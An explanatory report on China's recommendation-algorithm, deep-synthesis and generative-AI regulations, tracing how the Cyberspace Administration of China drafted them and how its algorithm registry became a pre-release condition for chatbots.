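# China's Recommendation-Algorithm Rules and Algorithm Registry as the Template for Its Generative AI Regulation

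## What the three regulations require

Between 2021 and 2023 the Chinese government issued three binding regulations on algorithms and artificial intelligence. The Recommendation Provisions govern the software that selects what people see in apps. The Deep Synthesis Provisions govern AI-generated and AI-edited media. The Interim Measures govern generative AI services offered to the public, such as chatbots. The Recommendation Provisions also created an algorithm registry, an online system in which companies record certain algorithms with the state, and both later regulations require filings in the same registry. Matt Sheehan's *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues that other governments can learn from the structure of these rules even if they reject the content.

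A recommendation algorithm predicts what a user will want next from what is known about that user. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated Chinese commentary on the rules, gives the examples of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site that predicts which answers a person will read; Baidu, a search engine that predicts which results will interest them; and Taobao, a shopping site that predicts which goods they will buy. A large internet company holds thousands of facts about an ordinary user, from age and phone model to past purchases. In a simple statistical model, each fact has a weight, so an engineer can see which facts produced a recommendation. Deep neural networks put the facts through many layers of calculation, and even their engineers often cannot say why an item was recommended, which complicates rules that require a company to explain its algorithm.

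The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted all three regulations. It began in 2011 as a government office for managing online content, and laws passed in 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and privacy to its work. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an article from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes the CAC as a hybrid of party and state. It makes rules, grants licences and punishes companies as a ministry would, but it sits under the Central Committee of the Communist Party and does not publish its budget. The Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers said in an interview with Mercy Kuo, *In a League of Its Own* (2023), that the CAC also houses the secretariat of a cybersecurity commission chaired by Xi Jinping.

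Chinese law distinguishes a licence, which a company must obtain before it opens for business, from a filing (*beian*), which gives the state information for its records and can be made after the company starts operating. The Recommendation Provisions contain both. Article 13 requires a platform that carries news to have an internet news permit, which is a licence. Article 24 requires a platform whose algorithms can sway opinion to file within ten working days of starting the service. Article 25 gives officials 30 working days to process the filing, and the only ground for refusal it lists is incomplete paperwork.

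| Regulation | Draft | Signed | In force | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation Provisions | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC and three other bodies |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC and two other bodies |
| Interim Measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other bodies |

Sheehan calls this approach vertical because each regulation targets a particular application of the technology. A horizontal law, such as the European Union's AI Act, is meant to cover all applications. The difference is one of degree, because the Recommendation Provisions alone cover software ranging from social media feeds to tools that estimate meal delivery times, and a single product can fall under all three Chinese regulations.

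### The Recommendation Provisions

The text never uses the term "artificial intelligence", as Sheehan (2024) notes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. Article 2 lists five types of algorithm: "generative or synthetic", personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and "dispatching and decision-making" (DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). Any company that uses one of them to provide information to users in mainland China is a provider of "algorithmic recommendation services". The dispatching type covers food delivery and ride-hailing. The generative type could already cover AI-written text and AI-made images eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

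The content duties begin with Article 6, which obliges providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", which in Chinese official language means values the party endorses, and to spread "positive energy". To put this into practice, Article 11 requires platforms to have a mechanism for manual intervention and to place approved content where people look most, including front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion or evade supervision, so platforms must adjust what users see to favour official values but may not do so for their own purposes.

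Under Article 8, companies may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Under Article 10, they may not enter unlawful or "harmful" keywords into a user's profile and recommend content on that basis. An early labelling rule in Article 9 requires a platform that finds unlabelled synthetic content to label it before letting it spread further.

A separate chapter gives users rights, and here the text resembles consumer law in other countries. Providers must tell users that an algorithm is at work and publish its basic principles and purpose (Article 16). Article 17 adds three things:

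- Users must get either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns the recommendations off. If they use the switch, the service must stop at once.
- They must be able to select or delete the tags that the company uses to personalise what they see.
- Where an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests, the company must give an explanation and bears legal liability.

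Major apps had added a switch to turn off personalisation by the time the regulation took effect, according to the commentary that CSIS translated. Its author, an IT professional, tried the switch on Zhihu and Taobao. Even when looking for the setting, the author needed a fair amount of time to find it in several apps, and suggested that regulators require consent before personalisation starts. Article 17 does not require that consent, so personalisation stays on until a user turns it off.

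Article 20 protects people who get their work through an app, such as delivery riders. Companies must safeguard their pay, rest and holidays, and must improve the algorithms that assign orders, calculate wages and set working hours. The article sets no minimum pay rate or maximum shift length. Article 21 forbids companies to use a customer's habits and preferences to impose "unreasonably differentiated" prices or other terms, but it doesn't define what is unreasonable. Separate articles protect minors, chiefly from addiction, and the elderly, chiefly from fraud. The CAC was working on a regulation about online content when public pressure and other agencies' concerns led it to add several of these provisions.

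The filing duty in Article 24 of the Recommendation Provisions applies only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The phrase already appeared in a 2018 CAC regulation, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). That regulation applies it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming, mini-apps and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can incite people to specific activities. This covers nearly every popular service on the Chinese internet. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, traces the 2018 rule to a fear of being caught unprepared by shocks from new technology.

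A company that meets the description must file its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. Under Article 27, it must also carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations". This most likely refers to the 2018 regulation, which uses the same trigger phrase in its title. That regulation's assessment covers staffing, checks on users' real identities, logs of user activity, measures against unlawful content and arrangements for helping the police and state security. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm.

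Companies have up to ten working days after launch to file their algorithms, but under the 2018 regulation they must submit the security assessment report for a new service before it goes online. Officials review that report on paper and can order the company to repeat the assessment. So even in 2022 the law let officials see assessments of some services before release, although no article required companies to wait for approval before launching.

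The written penalties are light. Under Article 31, a company that breaches the articles on the off switch, user complaints or filing, among others, first gets a warning and a deadline for correction. Officials suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,600 to 16,000 US dollars at the exchange rate of the time) only if it refuses or the circumstances are grave. A company that files false information risks the same fine and loses its filing (Article 33). The duties on mainstream values, delivery workers and price discrimination carry no fine of their own, so officials punish those breaches under whatever other law applies (Article 32).

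A company can lose more than these small fines, however, because Article 31 applies only where no higher law sets its own penalty. Article 1 names three such laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as the basis of the regulation. According to DigiChina, the CAC used those three laws to fine the ride-hailing company DiDi 1.2 billion US dollars in 2022.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

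"Deep synthesis" is a Chinese regulatory term for using machine learning and similar techniques to create or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in full in English from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, cover music generation, image restoration and question-and-answer dialogue as well as face swapping and voice imitation. China therefore regulated most of what people now call generative AI from January 2023.

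The main addition is a pair of marking duties. Article 16 requires every provider to watermark content that users make or edit with its service, using a technical mark that does not interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label wherever the content might confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that simulate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic immersive scenes. Providers of other tools need only give users a way to add such a label. Article 18 bans anyone from removing or hiding either kind of mark.

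Article 9 requires providers to verify each user's identity, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and to refuse publication services to anyone they have not verified. Providers must also review users' inputs and the resulting outputs (Article 10), and must act to dispel rumours when someone has used the service to spread false information (Article 11).

A company that offers face or voice editing must prompt its users to notify the person whose face or voice they are editing and to obtain that person's separate consent (Article 14), but it does not have to check that they did so. Article 15 requires a security assessment for these tools, and for tools that can generate objects or scenes related to national security or the nation's image.

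The Deep Synthesis Provisions also cover "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind somebody else's service. The Recommendation Provisions had not singled out this group. Article 19 requires service providers with public opinion properties to file, and the translation in the legal database CYRILLA specifies that they file under the Recommendation Provisions. Technical supporters follow the same procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE model, which has one filing as a service provider for the consumer app and another as technical support for products that Baidu sells to businesses.

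The regulation sets no fines and refers to other laws for punishment (Article 22). It also relies on app stores for enforcement, which must check whether a deep synthesis service has completed its security assessment and filing, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules (Article 13).

### The Interim Measures

Three months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft regulation on generative AI. It covered nearly the same products but put new emphasis on text and training data. The CAC's final version, the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management*, is much milder. Seven bodies, including the ministries for education, science and industry, signed it on 10 July 2023.

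Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA's English text) applies the rules to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. A laboratory can therefore train any model, and a bank can run a chatbot for its own staff, without falling under these rules. Selling access through a programming interface does not in itself exempt a company, because Article 22 counts that as providing a service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other agencies under Article 20, and they can use technical measures to block it.

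Training data is the largest new subject. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the data's quality, including its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 8 requires clear labelling rules, training for labellers and spot checks of their work when data is labelled by hand. Officials who inspect a service may ask where its training data came from and how it was labelled (Article 19).

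Article 4 requires chatbot providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. This is a duty to make an effort, so a company can comply even if its model still makes things up. The rules on political content have no such qualification. Generated material must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not incite subversion or separatism or harm the nation's image.

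Article 9, which may be the regulation's most demanding provision, gives providers the legal responsibility of a producer of online content. A chatbot company is therefore responsible for its chatbot's output as if it had written it, unlike a video platform, which distributes what others have made and whose duties mostly concern what it promotes and removes. When a chatbot company finds illegal output, it must stop generating it, correct the model by means such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities (Article 14).

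For labels and for filing, the drafters wrote almost nothing new. Article 12 tells providers to label images and video under the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 17 deals with filing, and it is worth setting beside Article 24 of the Recommendation Provisions:

| | Article 24, Recommendation Provisions | Article 17, Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities | The same |
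| Deadline | Ten working days after the service starts | None of its own |
| Contents | Six named items, including a self-assessment report | None of its own |
| Later changes | Ten working days to report a change, 20 to cancel after closing | None of its own |
| Security assessment | In a separate article (27) | In the same sentence, ahead of filing |

Where the right-hand column is blank, the rule in the left-hand column applies, because Article 17 requires providers to complete the formalities "in accordance with" the Recommendation Provisions. Under a literal reading, a company could launch a chatbot and file its algorithm the following week, just as it would for a video feed. Bit Wise also infers from the ten-day period that the registry's designers intended a simple registration after release. In practice, however, the authorities came to test public chatbots before allowing their release,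 under a procedure that none of the three regulations describes.

### One company, three products

A company might run a short-video feed, add a tool that puts the user's face on a film actor's body, and then launch a chatbot.

The feed falls under the Recommendation Provisions. The company must keep approved content on the front page and in the trending list, let users switch off recommendations and control their tags, and keep minors away from harmful or addictive material. Short video is on the 2018 list of services with public opinion properties, so the company must also do a security assessment and file the algorithm. If the feed both personalises videos and ranks trending topics, it may need more than one filing, because each algorithm is registered separately. Sheehan reports that some companies had to complete more than five filings for a single app.

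The Deep Synthesis Provisions apply to the face-swap tool. The company must verify users' identities, review the photographs they upload and the clips the tool produces, and prompt users to get the actor's consent. It must also do a security assessment because the tool edits faces. Each clip must carry a hidden mark, as well as a visible label because a swapped face can mislead people. If a user posts an unlabeled clip from a competitor's tool, the Recommendation Provisions require the company to add a label before its feed can continue distributing the clip. The Interim Measures, including their rules on training data, also apply because the tool generates video for the public.

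The chatbot falls under all three. The Interim Measures govern its training data and make the company responsible for its output. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, which explicitly cover "smart dialogue", require identity checks and labels. The Recommendation Provisions set out the filing procedure. If the company also licenses the model to an online shop for a customer-service bot, it becomes a technical supporter and may have to file again in that role.

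If the company files nothing, it can expect a warning and a deadline for the feed, then a fine of at most 100,000 yuan if it still refuses. For the chatbot, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The face-swap app may be stopped before the authorities act, because app stores must check for a filing themselves. A company that depends on downloads will mind losing its place in the stores much more than the fine.

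## How the rules were made

Sheehan breaks a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements and then looks for the source of each one. He can search Chinese state media for the first appearances of an unusual phrase such as "algorithmic recommendation" and see what people were complaining about at the time. He calls this reverse engineering, and he hopes to use it to predict what officials will regulate next.

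He sorts the influences he finds into a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. **Real-world roots.** A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit what the government can do about it.
2. **Xi Jinping and party ideology.** These shape whether officials see a problem at all, and how they understand it.
3. **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over solutions.
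4. **The party and state bureaucracies.** Ministries compete over the proposals and turn some of them into rules.

Ideas "pinball" between these layers rather than passing through them in order, and according to Sheehan, most of the work on AI rules happens in the last two. His method starts from the final text, so it is biased toward ideas that succeeded and misses the ones officials rejected. It can therefore show that outsiders sometimes influence a Chinese regulation, but not how often they try and fail.

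### The news app without an editor

The content duties in the Recommendation Provisions go back to Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a news app launched in 2012 by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. An algorithm filled each user's feed according to their interests, so two people could see quite different news on the same morning.

In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that the Toutiao app's only aim was to match people with content that interested them, vulgar or not. He said Toutiao was not a media company, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. Earlier that year Xi had demanded that official media serve the party. On 23 December the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published an editorial arguing, without naming Toutiao, that editors-in-chief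 were even more necessary in an era of algorithms.

From 18 to 20 September 2017 the newspaper's website ran an article a day criticising recommendation algorithms, mainly Toutiao's. One blamed the spread of vulgar content on algorithms replacing human editors. Another warned of an "information cocoon" that keeps readers away from other viewpoints. The last accused Toutiao of copyright infringement and asked the government to improve its regulations. Sheehan reads such articles as signals to lower-level officials. That December the CAC's Beijing office called in Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its social news feed with a "New Era" channel that promoted the party's line. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which carried jokes and memes. Zhang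 apologised and promised to bring the company's algorithms into line with national values.

Some of the complaints were fair. State television had caught Toutiao showing dubious medical advertisements, and an employee of another news app told Sheehan that their team put more sexual content into people's feeds whenever monthly user numbers fell. But Sheehan thinks the party's main concern was control over which stories people see. Officials could always hold someone at a newspaper or an ordinary website responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao had no such person. The later rules require platforms to intervene by hand in trending lists, which more or less restores the role of editor-in-chief.

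### From stopgaps to a drafting routine

Punishing individual companies gave the rest of the industry no instructions. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and state institutions, to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or sounds made with AI). The committee wrote a "self-discipline pledge" for companies and a set of technical requirements. By 2020 the requirements had become a certificate for news recommendation systems. The committee also gave CAC officials a chance to learn how the technology worked before they wrote binding rules.

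The CAC issued two regulations at the end of 2019 without waiting for that work to mature. The November rules on online audio and video banned the use of deep learning to make "fake news" and required conspicuous labels on fabricated footage. Sheehan considers them a hurried reply to Zao, a face-swapping app that had topped Apple's Chinese download chart within days of its release that August. December's regulation on the "online information content ecosystem" divided content into positive, negative and illegal, and directed platforms to use personalisation algorithms to promote the positive kind. It also directed them to respect users' right to choose, but did not define that right. Two years later the Recommendation Provisions made the right more specific by adding the off switch and the power to delete tags. Sheehan describes this pattern as iterative, with officials issuing a rule quickly,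 seeing where it falls short and writing another.

In December 2020 the party's Central Committee published a plan for lawmaking over the next five years. Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes both appeared in its long list of internet problems that needed legislation. The CAC now had a mandate from the top of the party, and it followed roughly this sequence for the two regulations that came next:

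1. One of the CAC's bureaus writes a draft with help from outside experts.
2. The CAC's other bureaus comment on it, followed by other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments from companies, scholars and the public.
4. The ministries comment again on a revised version.
5. The CAC issues the final text, and the ministries with a stake in the subject sign it too.

The experts matter because the CAC knows a great deal about censorship but much less about machine learning. Officials may consult more than a hundred people on one regulation, and they ask some of them to write parts of it. The choice of experts depends partly on which bureau is in charge, because bureau heads tend to call on people they already know. The CAC does not announce the lead bureau, but Sheehan infers from the addresses for public comments that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the first two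 regulations and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the third. The CAC's legal bureau still works on AI. Trivium China's *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026) describes an explainer that the bureau published on 3 June 2026 about new rules for human-like AI services.

When other agencies co-sign a regulation, the CAC gains allies and enforcement power, and the co-signers get a chance to add provisions. The final version of the Recommendation Provisions added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition, along with a new signatory, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which is the antitrust authority. Sheehan thinks the agency most likely asked for the clause. The industry and public security ministries signed both of the first two regulations. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which had dominated AI policy after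 2017, signed only the later Interim Measures, which deal with how companies train models.

Sheehan pieced this account together from outside the process, using published documents, counts of how often a term appears in state newspapers, a slide deck that the industry alliance put on its website, and his own conversations with advisers and company staff. He says that most of the drafting happens in private and that the CAC does not always reveal who sits on its expert groups. The advisers who talk to a foreign researcher may also overrate their own influence, or that of people like them.

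### Delivery riders

Article 20 protects people whose work an algorithm assigns. It is the provision furthest from an internet censor's usual interests, and the one for which Sheehan has the best evidence of outside influence.

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered food by scooter and electric bike, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, predicted delivery times and set the pay. As the companies competed, they tuned the algorithms to shorten delivery times and lower pay. Chinese labour sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying the riders.

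In September 2020 Renwu, a magazine belonging to a state-owned publishing house, used this research in a long article called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders running red lights and riding against the traffic to meet their deadlines. One said he saw a fellow rider killed by a bus and didn't stop, because his own order was late. The article spread rapidly and people were furious. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators dismissed these changes as shifting the burden onto customers.

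The government's response took most of a year. On 7 July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies told the platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC released its draft of the Recommendation Provisions, which included a clause on workers. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry had led to that clause. He lacks such direct testimony for most of his other cases. But the cabinet had already called for much the same thing by August, so it's hard to say whether the article alone would have been enough to produce the clause.

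The delivery companies did make some changes. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in 2022 that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan said in its public filing that it calculates four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. It is less clear whether riders are better off, and Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work is still gruelling and insecure.

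The authorities responded much more harshly to riders who tried to improve their own conditions. Strikes had increased in the years before the article, and police often detained the leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. Sheehan sees the arrests and the new protections as parts of the same approach, in which the state deals with the cause of public anger while punishing people who organise without permission. Only some expressions of public opinion therefore influence Chinese regulation. A magazine article and a wave of angry posts could move the CAC, whose job includes monitoring online discussion, but the police dealt with strikes.

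### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Deepfakes drew national attention in China in February 2019, when an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video went viral, and he apologised within two days. By April a legislative subcommittee had proposed a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness, and said ministries had asked it to deal with face-swapping.

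Tencent owns the WeChat messaging app, a film studio, streaming services and a large games business, and it hoped to use AI in all of them. The company was worried that the government had begun discussing the technology under a name that included the word "fake". In May 2020 its policy think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report that called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" term for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged that fraud and disinformation were real dangers and that some regulation might be necessary. It also described uses in entertainment, education and health care, and asked governments not to hurry.

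According to Sheehan, "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. The Central Committee still used "deepfakes" in December 2020. When the CAC published its draft in January 2022, it used "deep synthesis" in the title and "deepfakes" only in an accompanying article. The dates suggest that Tencent supplied the term, but Sheehan says he does not know how it reached the drafters. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked it up from the general discussion.

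Tencent's report may also have made the regulation broader than the company wanted. Officials had worried mainly about face-swapping, but the report covered many other kinds of AI-generated media to show how useful they were. The regulation adopted a similarly broad definition that includes AI-written text and image enhancement. Sheehan acknowledges that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway. If it did not, Tencent avoided a harsh rule on a few products but ended up with a milder one on nearly everything it hoped to build.

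### Three months of softening

Officials signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions on 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The new regulation already covered text generation, but officials had written it with faked faces and voices in mind. Labels are less useful on text, and a chatbot has far more uses than a face-swapping tool. Sheehan adds that the regulation applied only to online services, which left out AI that runs offline. The CAC decided to write another regulation and published a draft on 11 April 2023.

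The draft, available in full in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), was very strict. It required everything a model generated to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could promise. The final text, in AGORA's copy, differs most on four points:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (Article 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
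| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Providers take "effective measures" to increase these qualities (Article 7) |
| Forbidden output | Providers filter it and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur (Article 15) | Providers stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining (Article 14) |
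| Security assessment and filing | All services for the public, before launch (Article 6) | Only services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities (Article 17) |

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe the changes to the rules on output and training data as a shift from obligations about outcomes to obligations about conduct. They also note that the final text dropped the draft's small fines and its ban on profiling users based on what they type.

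Some changes loosened the rules less than they appear to. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final version dropped a clause making providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, but Article 7 still requires them to use data from lawful sources. The exemption from security assessments covers only products that can't sway public opinion, so most popular chatbots don't qualify. The final version also added a duty to report forbidden output to the authorities.

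The draft had met unusually open opposition. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, by Sun and Zeng, describes a proposal by seven Chinese scholars to limit security assessments to services that can actually influence public opinion, a limit that the final Article 17 adopts. Industry representatives and lawyers doubted that anyone could guarantee the truth of data taken from the open internet. Baidu, which had released its Ernie chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for changes, according to a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) also attributes the milder wording of the final rules to probable consultation with industry.

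The timing suggests that informal contacts mattered at least as much as the official consultation. Sun and Zeng report that comments closed on 10 May and the CAC approved the text internally on 23 May, which left only thirteen days to read the comments, agree on concessions and rewrite the regulation. Either officials had been listening throughout the comment period, or they made some of the changes after the internal approval, while the other ministries were deciding whether to sign.

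One of those ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was new to AI regulation. The NDRC, a powerful economic planning agency, signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five others. The Carnegie Endowment paper explains that the order of signatures indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The final text also gained several articles supporting innovation, shared computing power and public training data, which a planning agency tends to favour. Since the NDRC and the companies wanted similar changes, the final text doesn't show whose influence led to them.

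### How much came from the top

Sheehan argues that Xi Jinping has set the general direction of China's AI rules and left the details to others, although many foreign observers assume that Xi makes every important decision in China. Sheehan gives three reasons. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for these regulations. The texts lack the uncompromising character of policies that Xi ran personally, such as the Zero COVID lockdowns. And many provisions can be traced to the work of scholars and think tanks.

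These grounds are reasonable, but they rest mostly on a lack of evidence, and Sheehan's own method links at least one phrase in the Recommendation Provisions, "mainstream value orientations", to Xi. On 25 January 2019 Xi led a study visit to the People's Daily, where he called for mainstream values to guide algorithms. China Media Project noted at the time that all seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, attended. In the same speech, quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), Xi insisted on the correct "guidance of public opinion". The CAC's rule on the content ecosystem followed eleven months later. This doesn't show that Xi edited any clause, but the "direction" in this case was a specific demand about algorithms, and officials wrote it into law almost word for word.

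The Central Committee's list of December 2020 can also be interpreted in two ways. Sheehan treats it as a success for the CAC, which had claimed the two topics as its own responsibility and then persuaded the leadership to adopt them. It is equally plausible that detailed regulation began only once the leadership had ordered it.

Other accounts give more weight to the campaign against large technology companies that began in 2020. Officials stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, and fined Alibaba 2.8 billion US dollars. Qu and Shen treat the rules on content algorithms as part of that campaign in *Controlling hearts and minds*, from a South China Morning Post series on the antitrust crackdown. Qu reports in *China’s top propaganda agencies want to limit the role of algorithms* that the party's main propaganda agencies jointly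 asked for algorithms to play a smaller part in distributing content.

The Carnegie Endowment paper turns this into a general theory that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind. The paper comes from Sheehan's own think tank, so it is more a revision of his account than an outside criticism. In 2021 growth reached 8.4 percent, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and any harm from strict rules seemed tolerable. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, and youth unemployment stood at 21.3 percent. The week officials signed the Interim Measures, Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese politics, reported that the country's second-ranking leader had publicly encouraged the big internet platforms.

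This explains the timing better than the policy funnel does. Scholars and companies presumably disliked strict rules in 2021 too, but the leadership had reasons to listen to them in 2023. It explains the content less well. A general wish for control would not have produced a clause on riders' rest days, and the campaign against Toutiao and the 2019 rules both came before the crackdown. The theory also does not predict the April 2023 draft, which the CAC wrote in its usual strict style when the economy was already weak.

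Chinese scholars who advise the government tend to describe the process much as Sheehan does. Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) says that officials stepped in when particular applications began to cause public concern. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, told Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance* that AI regulators have to move fast and accept that their rules will be incomplete. Sheehan had named both scholars as important voices in the debate, so their accounts are hardly independent confirmation of his, and neither has much reason to emphasize orders from above.

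Sheehan's view of the leadership has shifted somewhat. In a 2026 interview with the newsletter aiproem, *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, he said he had been told that China's top leaders asked for more balance in AI policy in 2023 or 2024, because the CAC had focused too much on control. They put the NDRC in charge of coordinating the ministries. He described how it does this as "shrouded in secrecy".

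## The algorithm registry and how it became a condition of release

The Recommendation Provisions created the registry as a record of algorithms that companies were already running. By 2024 a company could not normally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until officials had tested it and accepted its filing. This change came mostly from how officials applied the rules.

### Where the idea came from

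Chinese authorities have long kept filing systems for such things as construction projects, published books and the colours of cars. According to Sheehan, these systems usually collect only a few basic facts. Internet regulators later extended the practice to non-commercial websites, and the CAC set up a filing system for blockchain services in 2019. A registry of algorithms was a small extension of this practice but not an inevitable one, since China had no registry of mobile apps until August 2023, when a law on online fraud required one.

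The earliest public proposal for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found came from the legal scholar Liu Deliang in 2016. Liu was speaking at a forum about a student who had died after bogus medical treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry that included Baidu's search algorithm, neither the public nor regulators could know whether the company had tampered with its results for money. In 2019 he went further and told the newspaper Legal Daily that companies should have to disclose their algorithms to the public.

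Another possible source is New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which the mayor had ordered. The directory was new when one of the experts the CAC was consulting on the Recommendation Provisions pointed to it. It explains what each tool is for, roughly how it works and sometimes what data it uses. One entry describes a model for assessing teachers that predicts how well students should do, given their earlier results, disabilities and economic disadvantage, and compares the prediction with what they achieved.

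Sheehan does not choose between these origins. China's own filing systems are enough to explain the registry's legal form, but not why the CAC published a short description of each algorithm, which earlier Chinese registries had not done. Liu or New York is a more likely influence on that decision. But New York's directory lets citizens see what their government does, while the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives most of its information to the state.

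### An ordinary filing, step by step

Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, compare the Chinese registry with a British one and list the paperwork that a Chinese company submits. Together with the text of the regulation, in DigiChina's translation, their list gives this procedure for a company with a new short-video feed:

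1. The company decides whether its service has public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities. A short-video feed does.
2. Within ten working days of launch, it submits its business licence, its website or app permit, a letter of commitment, and identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm.
3. It describes the algorithm, including its data sources, design and safeguards, and attaches a security self-assessment.
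4. It describes the product: where in the app users meet the algorithm, how many people use it each month, how they can control personalisation, and how the company protects minors.
5. Officials have 30 working days to check that the file is complete. If it is, they issue a filing number and publish an entry. If it isn't, they tell the company what is wrong.
6. The company displays the number in its app, with a link to the published entry.

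If the company files on the last permitted day and officials take all the time allowed, it receives the number 40 working days, or eight weeks, after launch, and it can run the feed in the meantime.

The self-assessment is the most substantial part of the file, and the CAC provides a different template for each of seven categories of algorithm. The template for personalised recommendation includes safeguards for content diversity. The dispatching template, which a food delivery company would use, drops the questions on content and covers how the company evaluates the algorithm's decisions. The two templates for generative AI, one for service providers and one for technical supporters, also cover the security of the model and its data.

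### What the public can see

The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that a typical entry was a single page with six short answers. Many were almost empty of detail. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a large microblogging site, amounts to this formula:

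(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

A reader cannot use the formula to reconstruct a ranking without knowing how and over what period Weibo measures each quantity, and how it sets the coefficient. The formula also has no term for manual intervention, which the Recommendation Provisions require on trending lists. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

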